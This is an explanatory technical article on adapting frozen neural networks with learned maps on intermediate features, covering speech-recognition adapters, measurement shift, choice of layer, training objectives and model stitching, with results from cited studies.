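# Adapting a frozen network to new data by learning a map on its intermediate features

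## What is frozen and what is learned

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below, transforms it with weights learned in training, and passes the result to the next layer. A trained network usually does well on data that resemble its training data and worse on other data. For example, a speech recogniser makes more mistakes on an unfamiliar accent, and a tissue-image classifier loses accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Researchers call the distribution of the training data the source and the new distribution the target.

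Feature adaptation freezes the network's weights and trains only a small map, inserted partway up the network, on the target data. The more obvious remedy, continuing to train the network on target examples, would change those weights. The map is meant to turn a target input's features (the activations at the layer where the map sits) into features like those that source inputs produce there, so that the layers above can process them as before.

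### One input through the network

A feature adapter is a learned map A inserted between two layers of a trained network. If g is the part of the network before A and h is the part after it, the original network computes h(g(x)) for an input x, and the adapted network computes h(A(g(x))). Training adjusts the weights of A and keeps those of g and h frozen, meaning fixed at their original values.

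*Linear Hidden Transformations for Adaptation of Hybrid ANN/HMM Models*, by Gemello, Mana and colleagues, describes a speech recogniser whose input is 273 numbers summarising seven consecutive frames of sound. Two hidden layers turn these into 315 numbers and then 300, from which the output layer computes a probability for each of the language's 600 to 1,000 phonetic units. The adapter A sits between the last hidden layer and the output layer. When a new speaker utters a vowel, the layers below the adapter, g, produce 300 numbers that differ from the usual ones for that vowel, because the voice is unlike those in the training set. A corrects them by multiplying them by a 300 × 300 matrix and adding 300 offsets. The output layer h then computes its probabilities from the corrected numbers, with the same weights as before. The adapter has 90,300 weights, against roughly 360,000 to 480,000 in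 the trained network.

A need not be linear, and the network need not be a classifier. Deixelberger and Steinberger (2026), in *The Domain Is a Residue*, used a small convolutional network as the adapter between an image encoder and a decoder that draws a picture from the encoder's features. The decoder had been trained on clear daytime frames. When it received the features of foggy frames directly, its pictures were no closer to real clear-weather frames than the foggy originals (a distance of 0.1096 against 0.1066). With the adapter in between, the distance fell to 0.0262. The adapter moved each feature map by only 13 to 14% of its length as a vector, while the features of an unrelated photograph lie about a full length away.

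### Other ways to adapt

Three common alternatives differ in where they make changes. In the table, a prime marks layers whose weights have changed.

| Approach | Adapted network | What changes | Target data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | h′(g′(x)) | Every weight | Labelled examples, preferably many |
| Last-layer retraining | h′(g(x)), with only the top layer of h new | The final step from features to output | Labelled examples, often few |
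| Input translation | h(g(T(x))) | Nothing in the network; a new map T rewrites the raw input | Usually unlabelled target inputs, plus source inputs to imitate |
| Feature adapter | h(A(g(x))) | Nothing in g or h; a new map A rewrites the features | Labelled, paired or unlabelled examples, depending on the training method |

Full fine-tuning can fit almost any shift if there are plenty of target examples. When there are few, it also fits chance patterns in them and can overwrite what the network learned from the source data. Last-layer retraining suits a shift in which the features still separate the classes and only the relation between features and labels has changed.

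Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, compared the effects of fine-tuning different layers. They trained an image model on source data, then fine-tuned one group of layers on a small labelled target set while keeping the others frozen. On medical images from hospitals outside the source data, the unadapted model was 86.2% accurate. Fine-tuning the last layer raised accuracy to 90.1%, fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 92.3%, and fine-tuning only the first layer, which turns image patches into features, raised it to 95.6%. On satellite images, fine-tuning the first layer added only half a point to a baseline of 35.5%, while fine-tuning the last three blocks raised accuracy to 44.9%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of shift. Hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which affects the features computed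 at the start of the network, whereas regions of the world differ in the shape and spacing of buildings.

These experiments retrained existing layers instead of adding a map, but they also support changing the network only where the shift enters. However, Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing to the shortage of target data, and on corrupted photographs the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as the target set grew.

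Input translation lets a person look at the result, but T must produce a complete input, including detail that the task does not need. Deixelberger and Steinberger compared their adapter with CycleGAN-Turbo, which fine-tunes an image generator to translate images between domains and needs a new generator for each pair of domains. The adapter had about 160 times fewer trainable weights and trained in under a fifth of the time. It did better on fog, better on one of two measures at night, and about equally well on snow, rain and haze, but it kept less of the scene's structure in every condition except fog. The encoder's features leave out much of how a scene looks, which makes weather easier to remove and the exact scene harder to keep.

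Some methods freeze h but let g change. According to *Decision Boundaries Matter* (2026), SHOT keeps the source classifier fixed and retrains the feature extractor below it. *Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy* (2025) trains a copy of the source encoder on unlabelled target images until its features match the source's, then passes them to a fixed predictor. Like feature adapters, these methods aim to give an unchanged h features it can use. They are more flexible because a retrained g can recover information that the old g discarded, but they need enough target data to train g well.

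### Why keep the network fixed

The most common reason to freeze a network is that target examples are scarce. In *Any2Act* (2026), a robot policy copies demonstrations, including ones from sources absent from its training. Each new source has only a few hundred paired examples, and fine-tuning the whole policy on so few risks overfitting and damaging its ability to follow any demonstrations. The policy therefore stays frozen, and each source gets its own small adapter, which acts only on that source's demonstrations.

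In other cases the source data are unavailable. A hospital may not be free to share patient images, and a company may release a model without its training set. *Decision Boundaries Matter* uses the term source-free adaptation for work with unlabelled target data and no access to the source samples. Without those samples, an engineer cannot mix old examples into the new training or easily check what it has damaged. But if the network is frozen, removing A restores the original exactly.

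Regulation can also be a reason to freeze a model. If a regulator has approved a medical classifier in one exact form, changing its weights may require new approval. Adding a feature adapter may not avoid this, because h(A(g(x))) can behave differently from the approved h(g(x)) even though the original weights are unchanged.

The last reason to freeze the network is that many domains can then share it, with a separate map A for each domain. Deixelberger and Steinberger trained their decoder once and used it for every kind of weather. Speech recognition systems took this approach much earlier, with a separate adapter for each speaker.

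### Origins in speech recognition

By the mid-1990s some speech recognisers used a neural network to estimate which speech sound each moment of audio contained. Networks trained on many voices did badly on voices unlike any of them. A network trained on a single speaker typically made half as many errors, but few users would record enough speech to train one. In *Speaker-adaptation for hybrid HMM-ANN continuous speech recognition system*, Neto, Almeida and colleagues (1995) tested several ways to adapt a general network to one person. In *Connectionist speaker normalization and adaptation*, presented at the same conference, Abrash, Franco and colleagues (1995) added a network that transformed the audio features before the main network received them.

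The linear input network, a single linear layer in front of the frozen recogniser, performed best in the work of Neto's group. In the notation above, it is an A applied directly to the audio features. *An Incremental Speaker-Adaptation Technique for Hybrid HMM-MLP Recognizer* (Neto, Martins and Almeida, 1996) describes how it is trained. The speaker's audio passes through the linear layer and then the recogniser, and the procedure computes the error at the output. It then backpropagates the error through the frozen layers and updates only the linear layer's weights.

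The linear layer starts as the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, so the adapted system begins as an exact copy of the general recogniser and training corrects a system that already works. A random start would feed the frozen layers features unlike anything in their training, and the first error signals would carry little information about the speaker. Adapters still use this kind of start. In the adapter of Deixelberger and Steinberger, the last layer's weights start at zero and its output is added to the original features, so at first the features pass through unchanged. Starting at the identity does not keep the adapter near it, which requires limiting the amount of training or adding a penalty.

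Neto's recogniser had about 1.6 million weights and 342 inputs, so the linear layer needed only about 117,000 weights. Having so few helped when there was little speech from the new speaker, and the layer then did better than retraining the whole network. With plenty of speech, it did about as well. On a test with four speakers, it lowered the word error rate from 23.1% to 20.0%, even though its training labels were the recogniser's own transcripts. With correct transcripts, the errors fell by 20 to 25%.

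Gemello, Mana and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptation of Hybrid ANN/HMM Models using Linear Hidden Transformations and Conservative Training*, moved the linear layer up into the network, between a hidden layer and the next layer. They reasoned that sounds are already easier to tell apart in the hidden features, so a simple correction can achieve more there. For eight speakers with 40 recorded sentences each, the general model's word error rate was 16.4%. Retraining the whole network lowered it to 15.3%, a linear input network to 13.9%, and the linear hidden network to 12.1%. Both linear layers used conservative training, an extra rule that protects sounds missing from the new recordings. Without it, the linear input network reached 14.6%.

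A linear hidden network can be merged into the next layer after training. If A(v) = Mv + c and the next layer computes Wz + b, together they compute (WM)v + (Wc + b), which is a single layer of the original size. The adapted recogniser therefore differs from the original only in that layer's parameters. The change is restricted because the same matrix M acts on the weights of every output unit. Sharing M lets a few sentences improve the recognition of many sounds, but it also means that adapting to the sounds a speaker happened to pronounce shifts the scores of all the others.

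As networks grew, even one full matrix became too large to learn from one person's recordings. In a modern recogniser it can hold millions of weights (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Confidence Score Based Speaker Adaptation of Conformer Speech Recognition Systems*). A common solution is to keep only the diagonal, which scales each hidden unit up or down. Swietojanski, Li and Renals (2016), in *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation*, did this in networks with six hidden layers of 2,048 units. This takes about 12,000 numbers per speaker, while a full matrix at just one of those layers would take over four million. Word errors fell by 5% to 23%, depending on the task.

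Bell, Fainberg and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition*, pooled results from 47 studies and found that added linear transforms cut errors by 6.7% on average, against 13.9% for retraining some of the existing weights. This gap does not show that retraining would work better on any given problem, because the studies differ in task and amount of adaptation data, and retraining benefits more from large amounts. In a direct comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model*, adapted a strong recogniser of standard Mandarin to ten speakers with regional accents. The linear input network helped, but less than rescaling the hidden units or retraining the whole network with a penalty for drifting from its original outputs. The penalised retraining was clearly best for the heaviest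 accents.

### Adapters in language models

In work on language models, "adapter" usually refers to a different design. In the standard version, which *CrossEarth-Gate* (2025) describes, two small modules go into every layer of a frozen network, and each compresses the features into a short vector and expands them again. The modules are usually meant to teach the model a new task, so their output need not resemble the features the original network produced at that point. Because they sit in every layer, they leave no unmodified stretch of network above them. The same holds for low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable correction to the weights of existing layers. The argument that follows concerns maps whose output is meant to resemble source features.

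### Why old behaviour might carry over

A frozen layer always gives the same output for the same features. If A maps the features of a foggy photograph to exactly those that the same scene would have produced in clear weather, then h computes every output as it would for the clear photograph, including outputs that nobody checked while fitting A. If the network had learned to refuse certain requests, it would still refuse them.

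The conclusion rests on three premises. A map that makes this correction has to exist. Training has to find that map rather than another that scores just as well. And the map has to keep working on inputs that were not in the adaptation data.

A correcting map exists only if g keeps the information that h needs. If fog makes g produce the same features for a cyclist and an empty road, no map placed after g can distinguish the two scenes.

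Training can also produce the wrong map. Deixelberger and Steinberger scored their adapter only on whether a second network could distinguish its output from real clear-weather features. The adapter either stayed at the identity or shifted the features in directions that hardly affect the frozen decoder, so the picture barely changed. It removed the fog only when the second network evaluated the finished picture and the error signal passed back through the decoder.

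The earliest clear warning about inputs missing from the adaptation data comes from the longer paper by Gemello and colleagues. They fitted a linear hidden network to about 3,000 Italian utterances from a noisy channel, with a small vocabulary that covered few of the language's sounds. The word error rate on that task fell from 24.0% to 9.8%. On general Italian speech, the same adapter raised it from 29.3% to 152.1% (the rate can pass 100% because wrongly inserted words count as errors). Conservative training reduced this to 44.2%, still well above the unadapted system. Without conservative training, retraining all the original weights gave 126.6% on general speech, so freezing them had protected it no better.

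## When a correcting map exists

Whether any map can undo a shift depends on what the network learned from the source data and how much of that is still present at the layer where the map is applied. The two domains must have the same content, and the frozen layers below the map must preserve it.

### Measurement shift

In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2022) suppose that every example has some underlying content L, such as the shapes and positions of the objects in a scene. The source recording process turns this content into the input m_s(L), and the target process turns it into m_t(L). The label depends only on L. A new scanner, a different tissue stain or a change of lighting alters the recording but not the content. They call the change a measurement shift if recovering the old features is enough to recover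 the network's performance.

Their own method retrains the layers below the classifier. For a feature adapter, which leaves those layers frozen, the goal becomes

A(g(m_t(L))) = g(m_s(L)) for every L.

A shift is correctable at a given layer if some map A satisfies this equation.

In a simple example, the content is either −1 or +1, and so is the label. The input is one number, the content plus a random error of at most 0.5, plus an offset that is 0 in the source and 2 in the target. A classifier trained on the source can rely on the sign of the input. Every target input is positive, so this classifier gives them all the same label. Subtracting 2 from each target input fully restores its accuracy.

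Eastwood and colleagues tested a network that sorts images of tissue slides into tumour and normal. It was 99.3% accurate at the source hospital but averaged 55.8% at four others, barely better than guessing. Many networks rescale their activations using means and variances stored during training. Recomputing those values at the new hospitals, without labels or retraining, raised accuracy to 84.0%, so simple rescaling undid most of the loss. Retraining the lower layers until their feature distributions resembled the source's brought accuracy to 89.7%. The remaining gap may come from differences between the hospitals' patients rather than from measurement.

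Telling in advance whether a shift is of this kind requires knowing about the deployment. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose imaging and staining differ from the source's but whose patients have similar cancer rates.

### When the old features are the wrong ones

In an earlier version of the paper, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) point out that the two domains may share content that the source network never learned to extract. Networks often classify photographs by texture. A sketch of an animal keeps its shape but not its fur texture, so the feature the network relied on is missing. The meaning of a class can also change between domains. In one standard benchmark, the "desk chair" images in the two domains show quite different objects.

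To see what happens when the assumption fails, Eastwood and colleagues analysed VisDA-C, a benchmark in which a network learns twelve classes of object from computer-rendered images and is tested on photographs. The rendered "person" class contains only two people, shown from different angles and in different lighting, so a network can learn to recognise those two figures without learning what people look like. They compared their method, which restores the source features, with SHOT, which can learn new ones. They ran both with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

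| Set-up | Rendered images | Photographs, no adaptation | Photographs, features restored | Photographs, SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 99.8 | 10.4 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet pretraining | 99.6 | 47.0 | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet pretraining, equal class sizes | 99.7 | 44.6 | 82.8 | 85.0 |

Without pretraining, the network was almost perfect on rendered images but close to chance on photographs, and neither restoration nor SHOT helped much. High source accuracy therefore doesn't show that the features are worth restoring. With pretraining, the network already had features that work on photographs, and SHOT could recombine them in ways that restoration does not.

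The last row weakens the simplest reading of this result. Cars make up 8% of the rendered images but 19% of the photographs, and other classes differ too. This difference, called label shift, causes errors in any method that tries to make the two feature distributions equal. When Eastwood and colleagues gave every class the same share in both domains, SHOT's advantage fell from 9.2 points to 2.2. Most of the gap in the pretrained network therefore came from class frequencies, not missing features. The first row is better evidence that features were missing, though it still depends on the failure of methods that use no labels. Training a new classifier on the frozen features with labelled photographs would test more directly whether those features still separate the classes.

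### What the frozen layers discard

Even a pure measurement shift can be impossible to correct at a given layer. Suppose a machine sorts aspirin from vitamin tablets by the red and blue light they reflect. Under the factory lamp, aspirin reads (1, 3) and vitamins read (2, 1). The frozen layer g adds the two numbers, giving 4 for aspirin and 3 for vitamins. h outputs "aspirin" whenever the sum exceeds 3.5. A new lamp doubles the red light, so aspirin reads (2, 3) and vitamins read (4, 1). Now g gives 5 for both, and no map on its output can separate them.

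No map placed after g can repair this. Because g outputs 5 for both tablets, any map sends them to the same value, and h gives them the same label. If the tablets are equally common, h is wrong half the time. A larger adapter or more training data would not help, but halving the red reading before g would undo the shift.

A correcting map A exists at a layer exactly when any two contents that share a target feature also share a source feature. A can then send the shared target feature to the shared source feature, and nothing is lost, because h already gave those contents the same feature on source data. If their source features differ, A would have to produce two different outputs from one input. Real target features seldom coincide exactly, but they can be nearly equal for contents whose source features are far apart. A must then map nearly equal vectors to distant ones, which amplifies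 noise and takes many examples to learn.

Under the same rule, the success of the tissue-slide method does not establish that a feature adapter placed after the original g would have worked. That method retrains g, which still receives the raw input, so g could learn to halve the red reading.

Huang and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching*, put a number on this kind of loss. They study generators that produce samples of an outcome given a set of inputs Z, for example the possible prices of a diamond given its measurements. An encoder g, trained on source data and then frozen, compresses Z, and the generator for the target task sees only g(Z). If μ(Z) is the true average outcome in the target for inputs Z, then

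error ≥ E‖μ(Z) − E[μ(Z) | g(Z)]‖².

The error is the squared Wasserstein distance between the generated and the true outcomes, averaged over inputs. Roughly, it is the mean squared distance by which one would have to move the generated samples to turn them into true ones. The term E[μ(Z) | g(Z)] is the average outcome over all inputs that share a frozen feature. A generator that sees only the feature must treat all those inputs alike, so the average is the best centre it can choose, and the spread of the true averages around it remains as error. If aspirin tablets weigh 100 mg and vitamin tablets 200 mg, a generator that sees only the number 5 does best to centre its samples on 150 mg, and its squared error is at least 50², or 2,500. (Some of their generators also receive inputs specific to the target task. These join g(Z) in the condition.)

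The bound holds for every network above g, however its designers train it, so it covers any adapter followed by any version of h.

Huang and Huang propose a correction that uses the raw input rather than a map on frozen features. They add the output of a small second network to the encoder's output. The second network reads selected coordinates of the raw input, including ones that the encoder dropped. They fit it together with a new generator head on target data, and may add a penalty for moving the representation far from the source version. They state that an update computed from the frozen features alone could not recover the information that the encoder dropped.

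Their theorem gives conditions under which the corrected generator has lower error than the frozen one. Let δ be the size of the change that the representation needs, and suppose that a generator limited to the frozen information has an error of at least a fixed fraction of δ², however many target examples it trains on. The corrected generator's error comes from learning the correction and the head from the target sample, from errors in the source encoder, and from any mismatch that the correction cannot express. If the sum of these errors shrinks faster than δ², and the penalty tends to zero, the ratio of the corrected generator's error to the frozen generator's error tends to zero. A smooth correction takes fewer target examples to learn when it depends on fewer coordinates.

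In one worked example, the source outcome depends only on a variable V, while the target outcome also depends on a separate group of variables W. The source encoder keeps V and drops W because W made no difference in the source. The corrected generator learns the effect of W from target data, and its error goes to zero as the sample grows, unlike the frozen generator's.

The simulations used 1,024 target examples and up to 8,000 source examples. The corrected generator's error was 26% below the frozen generator's with one outcome and 18% below it with five. With ten outcomes and 500 input variables, the frozen generator performed best, which is consistent with the theory that learning the correction can add error. On diamond prices, transferring from Premium and Very Good cuts to Ideal ones, the correction gave the lowest prediction error, at 0.0636, compared with 0.0660 for the frozen encoder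 and 0.0691 for a flow-matching model trained only on target data. On superconductors, transferring from copper-based to iron-based materials with 256 target examples, the correction also beat the frozen encoder (0.351 against 0.412), but ignoring the source data worked better than either (0.318).

Huang and Huang refit the head, so their positive result doesn't show whether old behaviour survives. Only the error floor carries over to a network whose h stays frozen.

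### Choosing the layer

Each frozen layer below the map can lose information, which is a reason to place the map early. Gemello and colleagues placed theirs late, where sounds are already easier to separate. The best place depends on the shift, and the main evidence comes from retraining experiments.

In 2022 Lee and colleagues sorted seven shifts by where they enter the network, and added two natural ones, the hospital and satellite images described earlier. Input-level shifts corrupt the image, for example with noise or blur. Feature-level shifts keep the same classes but change their members, so "vegetables" covers different vegetables in source and target. Output-level shifts change the relation between features and labels. Lee and colleagues split each network into three or four blocks and a last layer, and compared tuning each part alone with tuning the whole network. They chose learning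 rates and stopping points on held-out target data and repeated each run three times.

On every shift, tuning one part of the network worked better than tuning all of it. The best part to tune was the first block for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts and the last layer for output-level shifts. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, tuning the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost three points on average, and it helped even with one labelled image per class.

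The pattern also held without labels. Lee and colleagues applied a method that makes the network's predictions on each test image more confident, and let the updates accumulate over the test set. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, updating the whole network raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.7%, and updating only the first two layers raised it to 75.5%. On corrupted ImageNet images, updating the whole network reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating the first block raised it to 49.0%. Their explanation is that a shift usually changes one step in the process that produced the data, so only the matching part of the network needs to change.

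One of their output-level shifts shows a limit of correcting maps in general. They replaced each CIFAR-10 label y with 9 − y, so that class 0 became class 9. The images and features stay the same, so there is nothing to restore. A map could still make a frozen h predict the new labels, but only by giving the images in each class the features of the wrong class.

Later work supports the link between the kind of shift and the place to adapt, but complicates it. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, fine-tuning one region of each model at a time and measuring how far its weights moved. Changes in appearance mostly moved weights in the vision encoder, and reworded instructions mostly moved weights in the language layers, while new objects affected both the vision encoder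 and the layers that produce actions. For a given shift, the region that moved most was the same in all five models and on a second benchmark. They acknowledge that weight movement is an imperfect guide to where adaptation is needed, because a large region can move to compensate for errors that arise elsewhere.

A real deployment can involve several changes at once. When Syed and colleagues combined altered appearance, clutter, new objects and reworded instructions, one of the models succeeded on 23.4% of tasks without adaptation. Putting a fixed number of trainable weights in the region that moved most raised this to 56.1%. Spreading the same number evenly across regions gave 62.4%, and dividing them according to each region's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% of full fine-tuning. A single map at a single layer resembles adapting only one region, so it may also fall short when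 a shift affects several regions.

For image corruptions, the evidence only partly supports the preference for early layers. *LeanTTA* (2025), which adapts small models on edge devices, found that leaving out the shallow layers reduced the gain from adaptation, even though most of the deeper layers showed a larger gap between training and test statistics. A correction can therefore work best in layers much earlier than those where the shift looks largest. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) found the intermediate layers of a ResNet-50 most sensitive to shift, but the pattern varied with the architecture and the dataset. In *FORGE* (2026), recalibrating eight selected layers of a small vision model recovered 19.6 points of accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 18.4 for all 21 layers. Developers could choose the layers beforehand, because a ranking made on some corruptions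 carried over to others.

Small changes to a frozen network often fall short on shifts other than corruption. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared ways of adapting CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, during use. Updating only its normalisation layers worked well on corrupted images but less well on natural shifts and on tasks with finely divided classes. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that predict fluid flow. Retraining only the normalisation and output layers, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. Adding small trainable modules throughout a frozen network came much closer to full fine-tuning on new shapes, with an error in predicted lift of 0.0412 against 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. Those modules resemble the adapters used in language models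 more than a single correcting map, so the result shows what a frozen network can still support but not that one map would be enough.

### Moving the decision boundary instead

A competing view is that the features often need no correction, because the frozen layers still separate the classes in the target data and the error comes from the classifier's decision boundary. In that case, the remedy is a form of last-layer retraining.

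*Decision Boundaries Matter* tests a detector of fake images on 14 target datasets with kinds of forgery absent from its training data, including AI-generated pictures, face swaps, edited photographs and forged documents. The source detector was 80.0% accurate on them. A new linear classifier, trained with target labels on the same frozen features, reached 93.8%, so the features still contained useful information that the old classifier was not using.

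Without labels the gain is much smaller. The proposed method provisionally labels the highest-scoring tenth of the target images as fake and the lowest-scoring tenth as real, then spreads these labels to images with similar features. It then adjusts 32 numbers that tilt the classifier's boundary, which brought accuracy to 84.4%. Moving only the detection threshold gave 82.2%, and SHOT gave 81.8%. Refitting all 769 of the classifier's weights on the same provisional labels gave 80.1%, almost no gain, so restricting the change mattered as much as choosing where to make it. The method was weakest on documents, at 67.9%. The source detector ranked images little better than chance on AI-generated documents, so the provisional labels there were poor.

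For a detector with a single score, fitting a new boundary and mapping the features can give identical scores, so these results are not evidence against feature maps in general. If the score is the dot product of a weight vector w and the features z, then replacing w with w′ gives the same scores as keeping w and first multiplying z by the matrix I + w(w′ − w)ᵀ/‖w‖². The choice matters when h has several layers or outputs, because a map that restored the source features would repair every output of h, while a new boundary repairs only one decision.

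The two views also suit different shifts. A slide from a new scanner has a counterpart, the image the old scanner would have produced, and a map can aim for that image's features. A forgery made by a new kind of image generator is new content, so it has no source counterpart for a map to restore. Moving the boundary doesn't require a counterpart, but it changes the classifier, so the detector's outputs on the original data can change too.

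## Learning the map from labels or from paired examples

Even when a correcting map exists, training may find a different map that also reduces the training error. Two kinds of supervision are common. Task-loss training uses labelled target examples and adjusts the adapter so that the frozen layers above it give the right answers. Direct matching uses pairs of inputs with the same content, one from each domain, and adjusts the adapter so that its output for the target input matches the features of the source input.

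### The two objectives

Task-loss training chooses the adapter's weights θ to minimise

E[ℓ(h(A_θ(g(x))), y)],

where ℓ measures the error between the network's output for a target input x and its label y. Each training step runs some labelled examples through g, A and h. Backpropagation then works down from the output error and finds how the error would change with each number entering h, and from that how it would change with each weight of A. As with the linear input networks of the 1990s, the error signal passes through the frozen layers but changes only the weights of A.

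For a linear adapter, A(v) = Mv + c, the gradient of the error with respect to M is d vᵀ, where v is the vector of target features and d is the gradient of the error with respect to the input of h. Row i of M therefore changes in proportion to dᵢ. If the output in question does not depend on feature i, dᵢ is zero and row i never changes.

Direct matching minimises

E‖A_θ(g(x_t)) − g(x_s)‖²,

where x_t and x_s are target and source recordings of the same content. It needs no labels and makes no use of h. For a linear adapter it also needs no gradual training. Put the target features of all the pairs into the rows of a matrix T, and the matching source features into the rows of S. The best M is then given by Mᵀ = T⁺S, where T⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. Adding a column of ones to T supplies the offsets c.

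An engineer with few pairs can restrict M to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. This version, the orthogonal Procrustes problem, also has an exact solution. If TᵀS has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best choice is Mᵀ = UVᵀ. For a 300 × 300 matrix, the restriction reduces the number of adjustable values from 90,000 to 44,850, but the map can no longer undo a shift that stretches some features more than others.

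Pairs are often harder to get than labels. A hospital can scan the same slide on its old and new machines, but nobody can record one person's speech in another person's voice. In *Learning to Exploit Multiple Vision Modalities by Using Grafted Networks*, Hu, Delbruck and Liu got pairs by recording with an ordinary camera and a new type of sensor at the same time. They used these unlabelled recordings to train new lower layers to produce features similar to those that a pretrained network computes from ordinary frames. They replaced g instead of adding a map after it, but a feature adapter could learn from the same kind of recording. Moschella (2024) reports in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* that a partial correspondence between two data sets is enough to translate one trained network's features into another's, provided the content is the same.

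### A perfect score with the wrong features

Suppose h has two outputs for chest X-rays. One predicts pneumonia when the first feature is positive, and the other predicts a fracture when the second feature is positive. On source images, each feature is +1 for patients with the corresponding condition and −1 for the rest. A new scanner reverses the sign of the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. Without an adapter, the pneumonia output is always wrong and the fracture output is always right.

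An engineer has labels only for pneumonia and tries the smallest possible adapter, which multiplies both features by a single number s that starts at 1. Training on the task loss makes s negative. The pneumonia output is then right for every patient, so the adapter scores 100% on the available labels, but it also makes the fracture output, which worked before, wrong for every patient.

A full 2 × 2 matrix fails in a different way. The row that produces the pneumonia feature learns the reversal. The row that produces the fracture feature keeps its starting values, because the pneumonia output does not depend on that row and so gives it no gradient. If the matrix starts at the identity, the fracture output stays correct, but only because this scanner did not change that feature. If the scanner had swapped the two features, training from the identity would still bring the pneumonia output to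 100% accuracy, but the adapter would keep sending the pneumonia signal to the fracture output. If each condition independently affected half the patients, the fracture output would then be right for only half of them.

Direct matching can determine both rows of the matrix from two patients scanned on both machines, without a diagnosis for either. In the original example, a patient with both conditions has features (−1, 1) on the new scanner and (1, 1) on the old one. A patient with only pneumonia has (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The only matrix that fits both pairs reverses the sign of the pneumonia feature and leaves the fracture feature unchanged.

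The pairs still have to include the right patients. If the adapter also has offsets and no patient in the pairs has a fracture, then copying the fracture feature and always outputting −1 fit the data equally well. The pseudoinverse picks the solution with the smallest weights, which outputs 0 for a patient with a fracture, on the decision boundary.

In a real network most outputs depend on most features, so few gradients are exactly zero, but the features can still change a lot without hurting accuracy. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) inserted a linear layer into a trained image classifier, starting from the identity. They trained the layer to make the features as unlike the originals as possible while keeping the classifier's accuracy. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1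 for how similarly two sets of features arrange the same inputs. The score fell from 1 to below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed. The experiment shows that a map can change the features this much and keep accuracy, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a map, because this layer was trained to change them.

### AdapterNet, a correction one can look at

An adapter on the raw input lets a person inspect what training on the task loss has produced. *AdapterNet* (Hazan, Shoshan and colleagues, 2018) put a small network in front of VGG16, a frozen image classifier, and trained it on labelled images from simulated new cameras. This is input translation trained with the task loss. The adapter had five layers, each of which only mixed the three colour values of a single pixel, so it had about 60 weights.

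One simulated camera rotated the colours by 150 degrees. The other raised the red, green and blue values to the powers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which changes brightness and colour together. Hazan and colleagues used 40,000 images for training and 5,000 for the final test. VGG16 was 65.5% accurate on the original images. The table gives its accuracy on the altered images, in per cent.

| Method | Rotated colours | Altered brightness |
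|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| Retrain the last layer | 48.2 | 43.6 |
| Retrain the last two layers | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| Retrain the last three layers | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| AdapterNet | 63.1 | 61.9 |

The adapter recovered most of the lost accuracy, while retraining the top of the network did not. This agrees with the later finding of Lee and colleagues that changes to the input are best corrected early in the network. The adapter failed to learn with standard random initialization, so Hazan and colleagues initialized it to the identity.

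The corrected images looked realistic, but they had more contrast than the originals and their colours did not always match. Hazan and colleagues suggest that the mismatched colours may not have mattered for classification. They would matter to another frozen output, such as one that names the colour of a car, and the accuracy figures don't measure that effect. An adapter in the middle of a network doesn't produce an image that can be checked for such errors.

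### Model stitching

To check whether an adapter has restored the right features, a researcher needs to know what those features were. They are known in model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable layer and keeps both halves frozen. Both complete networks can process the same image, so the exact features that the upper layers normally receive are available for every image. Researchers use stitching mainly to test whether two networks have learned similar features, but the trainable layer does the same job as a feature adapter and can be trained on either labels or these paired features.

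Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. On a 20-layer image classifier, training the map on the task loss gave nearly the original network's accuracy at almost every layer, and 80% of it at the worst layer. Matching the features directly by least squares worked fairly well at many layers but collapsed at others. Least squares penalizes an error in a feature by its size, whether or not the layers above depend on that feature. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained the least-squares map further on the task loss, the output error fell while the features moved further from the ones the receiving layers normally get.

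Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, examined where those features go. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, and stitched each layer to all the others, both within and between networks. They computed the direct-matching layer from 100 images, then started task-loss training from that solution and ran it for 30 passes through the data.

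If high accuracy after stitching meant that two layers had similar features, accuracy should be highest when a layer is stitched to itself or to its counterpart in another network of the same design. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this happened.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
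| Direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

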